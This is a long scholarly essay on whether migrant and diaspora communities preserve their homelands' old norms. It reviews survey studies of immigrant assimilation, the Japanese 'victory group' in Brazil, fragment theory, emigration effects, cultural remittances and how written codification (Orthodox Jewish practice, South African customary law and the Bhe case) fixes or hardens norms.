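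Röder cites an earlier finding by Norris and Inglehart that Muslim migrants' views on gender equality, sexual liberalisation, democracy and religion lay about half way between those of people in their countries of origin and those of people in their host countries. If migrants' values froze at departure and their homeland has since liberalised, they should now be more traditional than people there. On average, these migrants were less traditional. Their values could still be frozen if they were unusually liberal when they left, or if their homelands have since become more conservative, but in the popular story the homeland usually becomes more liberal than its emigrants.

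Gonnot and lo Polito (2023), in *Cultural Transmission and Political Attitudes*, used the same survey to compare 23,880 immigrants with natives on five issues in 16 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Among immigrants who had been in the country for at least ten years, the difference from natives had almost vanished on immigration policy and had shrunk by 80% on trust in political institutions. It had not shrunk at all on gay rights, though Gonnot and lo Polito call the evidence on that issue inconclusive overall.

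People who migrated as children may explain part of the disagreement with Röder. An adult who arrived at age five has been in the country for a long time and went to school there. Counting such people as immigrants therefore makes long-staying immigrants look more assimilated, even if nobody who arrived as an adult has changed. Gonnot and lo Polito left out those who had arrived young, while Röder's first generation included anyone born abroad to parents born abroad. This explanation is likely but not established, because the two studies also cover different countries and years.

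Immigrants' views can change even if the gap between them and natives never shrinks. Suppose acceptance of gay people rises from 60% to 75% among natives and from 40% to 55% among a group of immigrants who all arrived in the same year. The gap is still 20 points, so in a study of assimilation these immigrants would count as not having assimilated, even though their acceptance rose by 15 points, as much as natives' did. Western Europeans have generally become more accepting of homosexuality, so if the gap between them and immigrants stays constant, the immigrants must have become more accepting too.

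Migrants' views about women's work reflect both the country they come from and the one they live in. *Country-of-Origin Gender Ideology and Immigrants' Gender Role Attitudes Toward Women's Employment* (Pessin and Arpino, 2017) analysed answers from 16,339 immigrants and children of immigrants, with origins in 95 countries and living in 32. They were asked whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Those from countries where more people rejected the idea were more likely to reject it themselves, but this influence was weaker among long-term residents and in the second generation. People also tended towards the prevailing view in the country where they lived. Immigrants in countries more traditional than their own adapted less, which suggests that migrants give up unequal norms more readily than equal ones.

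These results cannot show whether migrants hold their home country's old norms or its current ones, however, because Pessin and Arpino measured opinion in the country of origin around the time of each survey. They compare a Turk who left in 1975, for example, with Turkey in 2008. If the answers are similar, the emigrant's views may have changed along with opinion at home, through satellite television and summer visits, or opinion at home may have barely changed. Using opinion from the year of departure instead would test value freezing much better, but few countries have surveys that go back far enough.

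Pessin and Arpino cite research that found no difference between generations in gender attitudes among Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese and Antillean immigrants in the Netherlands, and other research that found none among Turkish immigrants in Germany, France and the Netherlands. Religion seems to account for part of this stability. Diehl et al. (2009), in *Religiosity and Gender Equality*, found that strong religious commitment helped to preserve traditional attitudes and a traditional division of housework from one generation of Turks in Germany to the next. According to Glas (2023), earlier surveys had already refuted the broader claim, made by populist politicians, that Muslim migrants' faith will keep them traditional however long they stay.

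Broader values seem to shift even more readily than opinions on gender or sexuality. Rudnev (2013), in *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment*, studied 11,220 people who had moved from one European country to another. They rated how much they resembled imaginary people in short descriptions, such as someone who cares about tradition or about excitement. Their country of residence influenced these values more than their country of birth did. Rudnev had expected the opposite, which is what we would see if people's values set in early adulthood. Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation*, likewise report that immigrants in 27 EU countries come closer to natives' values over time. Both studies include people who arrived as children, which exaggerates the shift. People who can move freely within Europe may also choose a country that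 suits the values they already have.

### A parade committee's rule

Rules can be dated, so they can seem like good evidence of frozen norms. Cork had a gay and lesbian float 24 years before New York's St Patrick's parade admitted an Irish gay group. That gap makes it look as if Irish New Yorkers had kept the norms of the Ireland their families left.

The Irish half of the comparison is misleading. Sex between men was a crime in Ireland until 1993, so the organisers in Cork in 1992 were ahead of Irish law and quite possibly of Irish opinion. Voters approved same-sex marriage only in 2015, with 62% in favour.

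The Ancient Order of Hibernians, the fraternal society that ran New York's St Patrick's Day parade, was itself divided. In 1991 one of its Manhattan divisions invited members of the Irish Lesbian and Gay Organization to march with it, and Mayor David Dinkins walked alongside them. Some spectators jeered and threw beer, so the hostility came from the crowd as well as the organisers. From 1992 the parade's leaders kept the group out, and the courts left the decision to organisers. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Boston's parade, that a state could not force private organisers to include a gay group.

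New York's parade organizers ended their ban after outside pressure. Guinness withdrew its sponsorship in 2014, and in 2015 employees of NBCUniversal, whose local station broadcast the parade, became the first gay group to march under its own banner. An Irish gay group followed a year later. Opinion among Irish Americans may have changed gradually throughout these years, but the end of the ban shows only when the organizers gave in. To find the lag in opinion, researchers would need to have asked Irish Americans and people in Ireland the same question in the early 1990s.

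### Four generations in the United States

Most studies of migrants go no further than the migrants' children. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, records where respondents' grandparents were born and which country their ancestors came from. In *Culture*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2017) used 21 rounds of the survey, from the late 1970s to 2014, to compare four generations of Americans of British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican origin.

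Irish immigrants who arrived in the 1890s brought different values from those who arrived after the Second World War. Comparing today's first and fourth generations would therefore mix up change within families with change in Ireland between the two departures. To avoid this, Giavazzi and colleagues started with immigrants born around 1900 and compared them with later generations from the age groups to which their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren belonged. Each generation is a separate sample of people, not members of the same families. Few immigrants born around 1900 were still alive to answer the survey, so the first-generation samples are small for some countries.

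The main test in an earlier version of the paper was whether a group had moved at least halfway to the American norm by the fourth generation. For example, if first-generation Italians were 20 points from the norm on some question, the fourth generation had to be within 10. The result for each attitude was the proportion of groups that passed.

How persistent an attitude looks depends heavily on how many generations researchers follow. The children of immigrants still differed from other Americans in how much they trusted people, in ways that reflected the country their parents had left. By the fourth generation, these differences had become much smaller.

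This research measures how far migrant groups are from the host society. Giavazzi and colleagues did not compare Italian Americans with Italians, so if Italian Americans remain distinctive, they may have kept an old Italian norm, followed changes in Italy or developed a norm of their own. American opinion on sex and women's roles also changed a great deal over the period, so the argument about constant gaps applies here too. A group that stays ten points more conservative than other Americans for four generations can end up far more liberal than its first generation was.

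### Descendants' trust as a record of the homeland

Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, asked whether countries grow richer when their people trust one another. Reliable surveys of trust cover only recent decades, so they used the trust inherited by descendants of immigrants in the United States to estimate trust in earlier periods. They found that descendants' trust depends both on the country their ancestors came from and on when those ancestors arrived.

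If Americans whose families left a country before the First World War are more trusting than those whose families left the same country much later, the difference may reflect a decline in how trusting people in that country were between the two departures. Both groups live in the United States, so American conditions should affect them alike. Algan and Cahuc used estimates for each country at two dates to compare the country with itself, which let them set aside anything about it that never changes, such as its geography. They concluded that inherited trust had a sizeable effect on economic growth during the 20th century.

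The method assumes that descendants keep some trace of the level of trust at departure, though trust need not freeze completely. It also assumes that the emigrants of each period were similarly representative of their country. If those who left before 1914 were mostly poor farmers and those who left later were mostly graduates, the comparison would show a change in who emigrated rather than in how much people at home trusted each other.

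Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012), in *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, accepted that Algan and Cahuc's estimates of inherited trust correlate with growth but disputed the estimates. By their account, Algan and Cahuc estimated inherited trust in 1935 from people born before 1910, and inherited trust in 2000 from people born later. Anyone born before 1910 was over 60 when the American survey began in 1972, so the 1935 estimates rest on tiny samples for most countries of origin. Müller and colleagues also object that the World Values Survey of 2000, which supplied the figures for trust in the home countries, contains many anomalous results. When they replaced it with more reliable rounds, the link between inherited trust in 1935 and trust in the home country became much weaker. Their remaining objection, that Algan and Cahuc used two-tailed tests where one-tailed tests would do,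 seems minor, since a two-tailed test is harder to pass.

The small samples are the most serious problem. The weaker link is harder to interpret, because the method is meant to detect changes in trust at home. If trust in a country changed after 1935, the descendants' old level should match the country's present level poorly. The method exists because there is no survey of the homeland from the 1930s, so its results can't be checked directly against one.

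Giavazzi and colleagues note that Algan and Cahuc found a link with trust in the country of origin even among fourth-generation Americans alone. The research on four generations seems to contradict the idea that descendants carry a record of their ancestors' norms, but both findings can be true. If trust ranged from 30% to 60% across groups in the first generation and from 43% to 47% in the fourth, most of the difference would be gone, but the groups could still be in the same order. Sampling error can easily hide such small differences, especially in groups with only a few dozen members.

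The economic conclusion has held up less well. In *A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, Eder (2018) found that the original calculations matched trust and initial income to different points in time, which may have biased the estimates. Algan and Cahuc had run checks that might have removed the bias, but these had data problems and a missing term. After Eder corrected these errors, the checks no longer confirmed the main result.

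### Which norms last, and for how long

In the American research, the ranking of norms by how fast they converge is consistent at the extremes but not in the middle. In the first version of *Culture*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2014) reported that trust, views on redistribution, the importance of effort and attitudes to premarital sex all converged quickly. The slow group included belief in life after death, frequency of prayer, views of homosexuality, ease of divorce, abortion for any reason and general political outlook. In the 2017 version, trust and other attitudes to cooperation were still the fastest, but sexual morality as a whole was among the slowest, along with abortion, politics and the role of government. Gonnot and lo Polito's summary of the version published in 2019 also puts redistribution among the slower attitudes.

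The change of method may explain some of this. In the 2014 version, the first three generations came largely from families that had emigrated after the Second World War, while the fourth descended from the great migration of the early 20th century. The later version followed one line of descent and added Mexicans. The later version is the better guide where the two disagree, but its ranking is imprecise because it depends so much on the choice of families.

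| Kind of norm | Descendants of immigrants in the United States | Immigrants and their children in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and cooperation | Distinct in the second generation, much less so by the fourth | Trust in political institutions, a different kind of trust: 80% of the gap gone after ten years |
| Women's paid work | Intermediate, but faster than views on women in politics | Influence of the origin country weakens with length of stay and in the second generation, less so in very religious families |
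| Homosexuality and abortion | Among the slowest over four generations | On homosexuality, children more accepting than parents, but religious differences remain |
| Religion | Belief and prayer slow, attendance at services faster | Religious commitment helps keep gender norms stable between generations |
| Redistribution | Fast in the 2014 version, slow in later ones | Immigrants start level with natives and become relatively more conservative |

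In religion and sexual morality, a family's origins can still show after about a century. The contrast between prayer and churchgoing resembles the one Rosenthal and colleagues drew between values and behaviour. People can adopt their neighbours' habits, or drop a habit their neighbours do not share, without changing their private beliefs. Views on women's employment start to shift among the migrants themselves, and women tend to change sooner and further than men. Trust in other people takes more than one generation to adapt but has mostly adapted by the fourth.

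## Why a separated community might keep old norms

A community might keep an old norm for several reasons. Its members may not know that the homeland has changed, or they may never have been typical of the homeland. They may value the norm because their neighbours don't share it, or be past the age at which people change their minds. Or the homeland's average may have moved because they left. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same community, but they lead to different predictions, and only some of them could apply to a language model.

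### News that does not arrive

People can't follow a change they haven't heard about. A family on a remote farm without letters or newspapers will keep the norms it brought, much as the first children in a new colony kept their parents' speech. If missing news is the whole explanation, the family need not be especially attached to its old ways, and all its norms should fall behind together.

The Japanese in Brazil look like an extreme case. Most of them refused to believe in 1945 that Japan had lost the war. This belief was about a fact rather than a moral norm, so it is easier to check when the news arrived and how people responded.

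About 189,000 Japanese moved to Brazil before the war, according to Seth Jacobowitz's introduction to Fernando Morais's *Dirty Hearts* (2021). Most worked on plantations and farms in the interior and hoped to earn enough to go home. In 1938 the dictator Getúlio Vargas barred foreigners from speaking their own languages in public. Japanese-language newspapers stopped in 1941, and Brazil joined the Allies the next year. When Japan surrendered, 90% of the Japanese in Brazil refused to accept it, according to Daniela Carvalho. The community called those who believed Japan had won *kachigumi*, the victory group, and those who accepted the defeat *makegumi*, the defeat group. Members of Shindo Renmei, a secret society of *kachigumi*, killed 23 people and carried out 147 assaults between January 1946 and January 1947.

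The New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2008) blames the bans on radios and newspapers, which left most immigrants unaware of events abroad. Many community leaders accepted the defeat, while most ordinary people, especially in outlying areas, did not, which partly supports this explanation.

News of Japan's surrender did reach the Japanese community in Brazil. According to *Split and antagonism in the Japanese community (1)*, a history by Japan's parliamentary library, the National Diet Library, people there could hear a broadcast of Japan's acceptance of the Allied terms on 14 August 1945. They were stunned at first, but after some time many began to insist that the report was Allied propaganda and that Japan had won. In October some prominent immigrants received a copy of the emperor's statement ending the war through the Red Cross and passed it on, and those who believed Japan had won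 called them traitors. Newspapers from Japan followed in March 1946, and in September people in Japan sent 572 postcards to relatives and friends in Brazil. The killings ended in January 1947, but the two sides did not fully settle their quarrel until the mid-1950s.

Historians disagree about what kept the belief alive. In a dissertation on Shindo Renmei, Bahiense (2006) interprets the society as a strategy for preserving Japanese ethnicity and creating a Japanese Brazil. Jacobowitz puts more weight on what the immigrants stood to lose. A 1939 book reported that 85% of the Japanese in one region of São Paulo state wanted to return to Japan, and the defeat ended that hope. Jacobowitz also quotes the historian Rogério Dezem, who thinks the immigrants were caught between the nationalism of Japan's military government and that of Vargas.

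These accounts are compatible. After years of bans, the immigrants distrusted whatever Brazilians told them, and because they hoped to return, they had a reason to reject what they heard from Japan too. A lack of news therefore explains how the belief could take hold better than why it lasted. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who hid in the Philippine jungle for 29 years, showed a similar distrust. When a Japanese student found him in 1974, he refused to go home, and he surrendered only after his former commander came to relieve him of duty.

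A good test of the explanation is whether people drop the old norm once they hear the news from someone they trust. If they keep it, they must have another reason. People will often keep a moral norm, because although news can prove a belief about a war wrong, a Greek grandmother in Adelaide can learn that couples in Athens now live together before marriage and still think they shouldn't.

### Settlers who were never typical

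Founder effects can make a community differ from its homeland even if it has kept up with changes there. If the emigrants were unusual when they left, their descendants can still differ today.

The American political scientist Louis Hartz built a theory of whole societies on this idea in *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955) and *The Founding of New Societies* (1964). He argued that Europeans who settled overseas took only one fragment of Europe's range of ideologies with them. European liberals developed their ideas in conflict with an older feudal order, and socialists later developed theirs in conflict with liberals. In the American colonies, most settlers were already liberals in the tradition of John Locke, the English philosopher of individual rights and limited government. They had no aristocracy to fight, and no feudal tradition from which socialists could borrow a sense of the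 community as a whole. As Comment's *The Calgary School and the Future of Canada* summarises the theory, a collectivist conservatism survived in Britain and socialism grew strong there, while Americans kept to a narrow form of liberalism.

Hartz's theory makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the settlers were unrepresentative of the society they left, so C0 differed from S0. The second is that their politics then stopped developing because the opponents who would have forced it to change had stayed in Europe.

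The Canadian political scientist Gad Horowitz accepted much of this but objected that English Canada was not simply another liberal fragment. Its founders included the Loyalists, whom the victors of the American Revolution drove out for supporting the British Crown. They were mostly liberals too, but Horowitz argued that they brought a "tory touch", a belief in hierarchy and in duties to the community. Socialists share the tory's concern for the community and the liberal's belief in equality, so Canadian socialists could build on a tory tradition that American socialists lacked. Enter Stage Right (2018), a Canadian conservative magazine, describes the resulting view that socialism is a modern replacement for older communal values. Horowitz first made the argument in a 1966 essay and defended it against critics in *Notes on "Conservatism, Liberalism and Socialism in Canada"* (1978).

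Horowitz kept Hartz's idea that a fragment eventually "congeals", meaning that its ideology settles and newcomers adapt to it. Some Canadian scholars who otherwise learned from Horowitz rejected this, and described Canadian ideologies as continuing to develop through conflict, as Europe's had. The claim is hard to test without a way to predict when a society will congeal. French Canada is also difficult for the theory to explain. Its settlers came from a feudal society, so socialist parties should have done well there, but they did badly for decades.

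The tory touch is also hard to identify. According to Ajzenstat (2003), some scholars think it survives in the Conservative Party and others associate it with Canadian socialism, while both groups attribute public support for programmes such as medicare to it. A trait that can appear in opposing parties is difficult to rule out. The United States and Canada are also only two cases, and they differ in many ways besides their founders.

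The simpler claim that emigrants are unrepresentative has better evidence. *Migration and Cultural Change* (Rapoport, Sardoschau and Silve, 2020) reviews research in which emigrants differed from the people around them in religiosity, attitudes to risk, individualism and support for democracy. The German "Forty-Eighters", for example, left for the United States after the failed revolutions of 1848, so they were unlikely to be representative of Germans as a whole.

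Without a survey from the time of departure, researchers can test for a founder effect by comparing two communities whose founders left the same country at the same time but were different kinds of people. The communities should have kept the same old norms if the cause was a lack of news from home, but should have differed from the start if the cause was who their founders were.

### Norms that set a group apart

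A minority may hold on to a norm because its neighbours don't share it. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth argued in 1969 that ethnic groups can stay distinct despite constant contact, because people use certain differences to mark who belongs. A daughter's curfew or a ban on marrying outsiders can be such a marker. Following the rule shows which group a family belongs to only when other people nearby don't follow it, so more contact with outsiders can make people stricter.

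Bahiense's interpretation of Shindo Renmei fits this explanation. The timing fits too, since the society appeared in São Paulo in 1942, after years of pressure on the Japanese to assimilate. But the Japanese in Brazil were also worried about the war, and minorities defending their culture were not the only people who believed in a Japanese victory. According to the National Diet Library, some Japanese prisoners of war overseas believed in it too.

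People who use a norm to distinguish themselves from their neighbours may become stricter about it than the homeland ever was, which would give a retention share above 1. Lost contact alone should leave them no stricter than the homeland was when they left. When a norm marks a boundary, attachment to it should also rise if the neighbours are hostile and fall if they stop treating the group as different.

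Boundary marking may explain some public customs well without explaining why private religious belief is so durable. If norms last because they mark a boundary with outsiders, the survivors should mostly be norms that outsiders can see, such as rules about dress, food and marriage. The American research on four generations gives little support for this, because prayer outlasted churchgoing even though only churchgoing is visible to neighbours.

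### Adults with settled views

Another possibility is that most people form their moral views when young and then keep them. A society would then change mainly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with other views take their place. A woman who left a Greek village in 1960 and her sister who stayed would both keep the views of their youth, but only the sister would live among Greeks who grew up later.

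Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often American adults change their minds for good. They compared two models of how a person answers the same survey question at different times:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

Three interviews with the same person can help to separate the models. Suppose someone answers "yes" in the first interview and "no" in the second. If they have really changed their mind, the third answer should be "no". If they merely wavered or misread the question, the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer from the other two:

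third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally informative and there is no sign of lasting change. If φ is close to 1, people who change tend to stay changed.

They applied this to 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, with interviews two years apart. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of them, about 40%, and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. On most questions fewer than 1% of people appeared to make a lasting change, and the share was never above 5%. Views on gender, family and race were mostly settled by age 18. Gay rights were the main exception, with signs of updating on all six questions.

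One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about half of them, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference, about 18 people, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably too low, because some of the people who really changed would be among the expected 129. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Even 37 people would be under 2% of the sample.

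A larger limitation of the method is that if everyone's opinion moves the same distance in the same direction, α absorbs the change and φ does not register it. This matters for marijuana, where Kiley and Vaisey attribute the change in American opinion mainly to cohort replacement. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) reports that support for legalisation rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so after eight years they make up roughly one adult in seven. Even if all of them supported legalisation and everyone who died had opposed it, support would have risen only about half as much, so many adults must have changed their minds.

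It is harder to say which adults changed their views. Keskintürk and colleagues ran a million simulations of the marijuana panel, and 911 of them closely matched the real answers. In some of these, many people changed their views slightly, and in others a few people changed theirs a great deal.

Later research has also questioned how settled adults are. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries and found strong evidence that people change lastingly over their lives, though the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the two sides should have asked how much people change rather than whether they do. Using 609 questions from seven surveys,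 they found that change was common but generally small.

Tormos (2020) makes a stronger objection in *The Rhythm of Modernization*. Many baby boomers who were churchgoing and morally conservative in their youth later left the church and became more tolerant. Values in developed countries also changed faster than generational replacement alone would change them.

Moral questions may nevertheless be where cohort replacement matters most. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, studied 56 questions in eight countries from 1981 to 2020. For each question, they compared how much of the variation in answers was explained by birth cohort alone and by a model that also let each cohort change over time. A ratio of 1 between the two means that allowing for change within cohorts adds nothing. For Americans' views on homosexuality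 the ratio was about 0.67, so cohort mattered a lot, but views also changed within cohorts. They also asked 802 people how hard each topic was to discuss. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked among the hardest in most countries. Opinion on harder topics tended to change more through cohort replacement, although the effect was modest.

None of these surveys was designed to follow people who moved abroad, and emigration changes a person's surroundings far more than two ordinary years at home. Immigrants in Europe became more accepting of homosexuality the longer they stayed, which contradicts a strict version of the theory. The theory also explains little about emigrants' children, who form their views in the host society.

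Comparing emigrants with people of the same age who stayed in the same villages would directly test whether settled views explain the lag. If they explain all of it, the emigrants may be decades behind their homeland's average but should not differ from the peers who stayed.

### When departures change the homeland

Emigration can also create a gap without anyone changing their mind. If traditional people leave, the average view among those who remain becomes less traditional at once. Let m be the share of the population that leaves, L the share of the leavers who approve of some practice, and S0 the share of the whole population who approved before they left. Approval in the homeland then changes by

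m / (1 − m) × (S0 − L)

Suppose 40% of a population approves of divorce, but only 20% of those who emigrate do. If a tenth of the population leaves, approval at home rises to 42.2%. If a third leaves, it rises to 50%. In a later survey, the emigrants might seem to have kept old norms while people at home moved on, even though nobody at home had become more liberal.

Selective departure often works in the opposite direction. In *Does Emigration foster Conservatism?*, the social scientist Alice Evans notes that many educated young liberals have left eastern Europe, which may be one reason opinion in some countries there seems to have changed so little. The effect may go beyond the loss of their own views, since graduates often persuade their parents and some become journalists or politicians. But Evans also notes that the Baltic countries have liberalised while losing a great many people, so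 emigration can slow or disguise a change in opinion without determining its direction.

Maheshri (2022), in *Cultural Remittances and Diasporas*, expects the arithmetic effect to be negligible, because the countries in the study have populations at least ten times as large as the migration flows between them. That is convincing for any one pair of countries, but less so for a small country whose people have left for many destinations, because the departures add up.

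Researchers could test for selective departure by following the same people in the homeland over time. Departure is the likely cause if the homeland's average has shifted but the people who stayed have not changed, and the shift is largest in the regions that lost the most people.

### What migrants send home

Renewed contact also lets emigrants influence people at home. They pick up norms in the host society and pass them on to relatives and friends through calls, visits and community networks. Sociologists call these social remittances, by analogy with the money migrants send back, and Rapoport and colleagues call them cultural remittances.

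Rapoport and colleagues found that more migration between two countries was associated with greater similarity between them. They used the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2014 to measure the similarity of many pairs of home and host countries in three ways. They followed each pair over time, which removes the influence of permanent factors such as a shared language. They also accounted for the pair's trade and income differences, and for changes affecting each country as a whole in a given year.

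That result alone doesn't show which country's values changed. Migrants may spread their own values in the host country, or they may pass the host country's values back to their homeland. Rapoport and colleagues compared the evidence with what each process would predict and found that the main cause was the transfer of host values to the homeland. This is the reverse of the popular story, in which the homeland's values change while migrants keep the old ones.

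Several studies show that migrants can send home either more liberal or more traditional norms, depending on where they go. After Russia's financial crisis of 1998, large numbers of Moldovans went abroad, some to Russia and others to western democracies, and the two groups affected voting at home in opposite directions. In Morocco and Turkey, whose emigrants went largely to the West, communities with high emigration had lower birth rates than similar communities. In Egypt, communities with high emigration had higher birth rates. Many Egyptian emigrants went to the Gulf states, where families are larger.

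Countries whose emigrants go to the same places provide another test. Suppose many Turks and Tunisians live in France. If these migrants send French values home, Turkey and Tunisia should become more alike, which they would have no reason to do if migrants only brought values to France. Maheshri found this convergence in data on 34 indices of values and 105 countries over about three decades. It was strongest for political values, such as trust in public institutions and equality under the law. The test is not conclusive, because countries whose emigrants go to the same places might also share television channels or have similar political histories, but it supports the earlier result by a different method.

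Contact has also become much cheaper. A three-minute call from New York to London cost about $350 in 1931 and five cents in 2015, in constant dollars, according to Maheshri. A lack of news from home is therefore a less plausible reason for recent migrants to keep old norms than it was for earlier ones. Cheap contact also makes the retention share harder to interpret, because a small gap could mean that the emigrants followed their homeland or that the homeland followed them.

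The five explanations predict different things when a community that has been cut off gets back in touch with its homeland:

| Explanation | What should happen when contact resumes |
|---|---|
| Missing news | The old norms weaken together, once people hear of the change from a source they trust |
| Founder effects | News from home makes little difference, because the community was different from the start |
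| Boundary marking | The community keeps the norms that distinguish it from its neighbours, and may become stricter if those neighbours are hostile |
| Settled adult views | Older people barely change, while younger ones may |
| Selective departure | Neither side changes its mind, but emigrants who return shift the homeland's average back towards its old level |

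## What happens to norms when they are fixed in writing

A norm can also outlast the conditions it came from because somebody wrote it down. Most people learn norms by living among people who follow them. A child whose family waits for the grandmother to eat first also learns that they start without her when she is late and the food is getting cold. Someone who learns the rule from a book of manners learns only the exceptions the writer thought to include. Codification, which means writing a custom down as an authoritative rule, can keep a norm unchanged for a century or more, but it can also make people stricter than their grandparents were.

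### Orthodox Jews and the size of an olive

Haym Soloveitchik's *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994) describes such a change in the author's own community. Jewish religious law covers food, dress, work and rest as well as prayer, and scholars have written about it for well over a thousand years. But Soloveitchik, a historian, argues that Jews in central and eastern Europe mostly absorbed it from parents, friends and neighbours, a kind of learning he calls "mimetic".

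The customs people absorbed did not always match the books. Many families kept separate sinks, dish towels and cupboards for milk and meat, although the law requires little of this. In other matters they did less than the law seemed to demand. It forbids sorting on the Sabbath, yet Jews have always picked the bones out of their fish, and it is hard to explain why that isn't sorting. A late nineteenth-century scholar who took up the problem gave unconvincing reasons. Soloveitchik thinks the scholar assumed that so many observant people could not have been breaking the Sabbath for two thousand years. Such scholars treated common practice as evidence of what the law was.

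The best example of the change is the Passover meal, at which Jews must eat a piece of matzah, or unleavened bread, at least the size of an olive. People learned how much that was by watching their parents. In the mid-eighteenth century, scholars noticed that the usual amount did not fit the measures used elsewhere in Jewish law and concluded that it should be roughly doubled. Two of them were among the most famous Talmudists of modern times, but even the most learned circles kept eating the same amount. Around 1940 Rabbi Yeshayahu Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, published an essay that also called for roughly doubling the minimum. People began to follow his advice within a decade, and by the 1990s the larger piece was almost obligatory among younger religious Jews.

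Soloveitchik attributes this change to the breakup of the communities in which people had learned by watching. From the late nineteenth century, socialism, Zionism and secular life drew many Jews away from the old ways. Others emigrated to America and Palestine, and the Holocaust destroyed the communities that remained. In their new countries, Orthodox Jews could see other ways to live. Those who chose a religious life wanted to live it correctly, and they turned to books to learn how.

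Relying on books made Orthodox Jews stricter partly because authorities disagree. If three authorities set the minimum amount of matzah at 20, 30 and 50 grams, a family with a settled habit can ignore the dispute, but a family that relies on the books must eat 50 grams to be sure of satisfying all three. Soloveitchik calls this "maximum position compliance". He accepts the boundary-marking theory that groups also become stricter to set themselves apart from outsiders, but he doesn't think this is the whole explanation.

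The shift began in the mid-1950s among the immigrants' children and grandchildren, not the immigrants. The same families were taking up American habits, including restaurant meals, fashionable wigs and rock music with religious lyrics. A survey of migrants' attitudes could therefore have found them stricter or more assimilated, depending on the questions. They had not frozen the norms of the old country either. Many saw themselves as upholding their ancestors' ways, but they ate twice as much matzah as their ancestors had thought necessary.

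A critic of the essay, in Tradition Online's *Revisiting a "Rupture and Reconstruction" Response*, argues that Soloveitchik reversed cause and effect in explaining the spread of religious texts. That would mean the new books helped push family habit aside, rather than filling a gap it had left. The history of the matzah suggests otherwise, because the argument for a larger piece was almost two centuries old before people acted on it. But reliance on texts did begin before the Holocaust. The *Mishnah Berurah*, an influential legal code from around the turn of the twentieth century, already justified customs only by what the legal literature supported.

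The critic also objects that the essay rests on a personal version of history, and this objection is harder to answer. Soloveitchik has no figures on how many families changed their practice, and he writes that the value of his interpretation depends on whether readers recognise their own experience in it. Woolf points out in *Response* that the essay leaves out Mizrahi Jews, from the Middle East and North Africa, who had also learned their religion by living it. They would make a useful comparison because most also migrated, but the Holocaust did not destroy most of their communities.

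### Customary law in colonial Africa

British administrators in colonial Africa let Africans settle many questions of marriage, land and inheritance by "customary law". Courts needed to know what the customs were, and officials wrote them down. *Law, Custom and Social Order* (Chanock 1985) traces how this law formed in what are now Malawi and Zambia. It took shape during the colonial period itself, as Africans' ideas about law met those of the British and people tried to control the upheaval around them.

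Officials wanted a stable countryside and relied on chiefs and older men to provide it. When an elder explained local custom to a magistrate, he could describe how he wished people still behaved. The resulting rules strengthened the authority of men over women and of the old over the young.

The legal scholar Thandabantu Nhlapo describes how South African law treated African women as minors all their lives. Before colonial rule, everyone under the head of a household had been a minor in this sense, including unmarried sons and married sons who had not yet set up their own homes. Lawmakers made this a permanent legal status for women. Nhlapo adds that women lost the chance to use the flexibility of social norms to their own advantage.

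### The Bhe case

The Constitutional Court of South Africa dealt with an inheritance rule of this kind in *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004), which quotes Nhlapo. Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter in Cape Town, died without a will in 2002. He left a temporary shelter, the plot it stood on and some materials for the house he had meant to build. He was survived by two young daughters, who had depended on him, and their mother, Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker.

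A 1927 statute applied "Black law and custom" to the estates of most Africans who died without a will, and officials took this to mean that the nearest male relative in the male line inherited. The local magistrate therefore made Mgolombane's father, who lived in another province, the sole heir. The father planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral. In a case the court heard at the same time, Charlotte Shibi's brother had died and his estate had gone to a male cousin instead of to her.

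The judges all agreed that the 1927 provision was unconstitutional, because it assigned people to a legal system by race. They disagreed about what to do with the customary rule itself.

Deputy Chief Justice Pius Langa, writing for the majority, explained that under the rule the heir had once taken over the dead man's position as head of the family and had to support everyone who had depended on him. By 2004 many heirs lived far away and could take the property without supporting anyone. Customs might have adapted to this, but legislators, textbook writers and judges had written down the old rule and magistrates kept applying it, a result Langa called "fossilisation".

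South African lawyers therefore distinguish official customary law, which is found in statutes, textbooks and past judgments, from living customary law, which is what people in a community actually do. The two had come to differ. The country's Law Reform Commission reported that widows often took over their husbands' land, especially if they had young children, and that in some places the youngest son was replacing the eldest as heir.

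The court could have adopted the living rule, but Langa did not think it had enough evidence to say what that rule was. Families were adapting in different ways, and the commission had also found relatives evicting widows. Leaving the matter to later cases would have been slow and produced different answers to the same question. The majority struck down the male-only rule for inheriting property because it violated women's rights to equality and dignity. Until Parliament passed a new law, the general inheritance statute would apply, with changes to cover men with several wives. The two girls inherited their father's estate.

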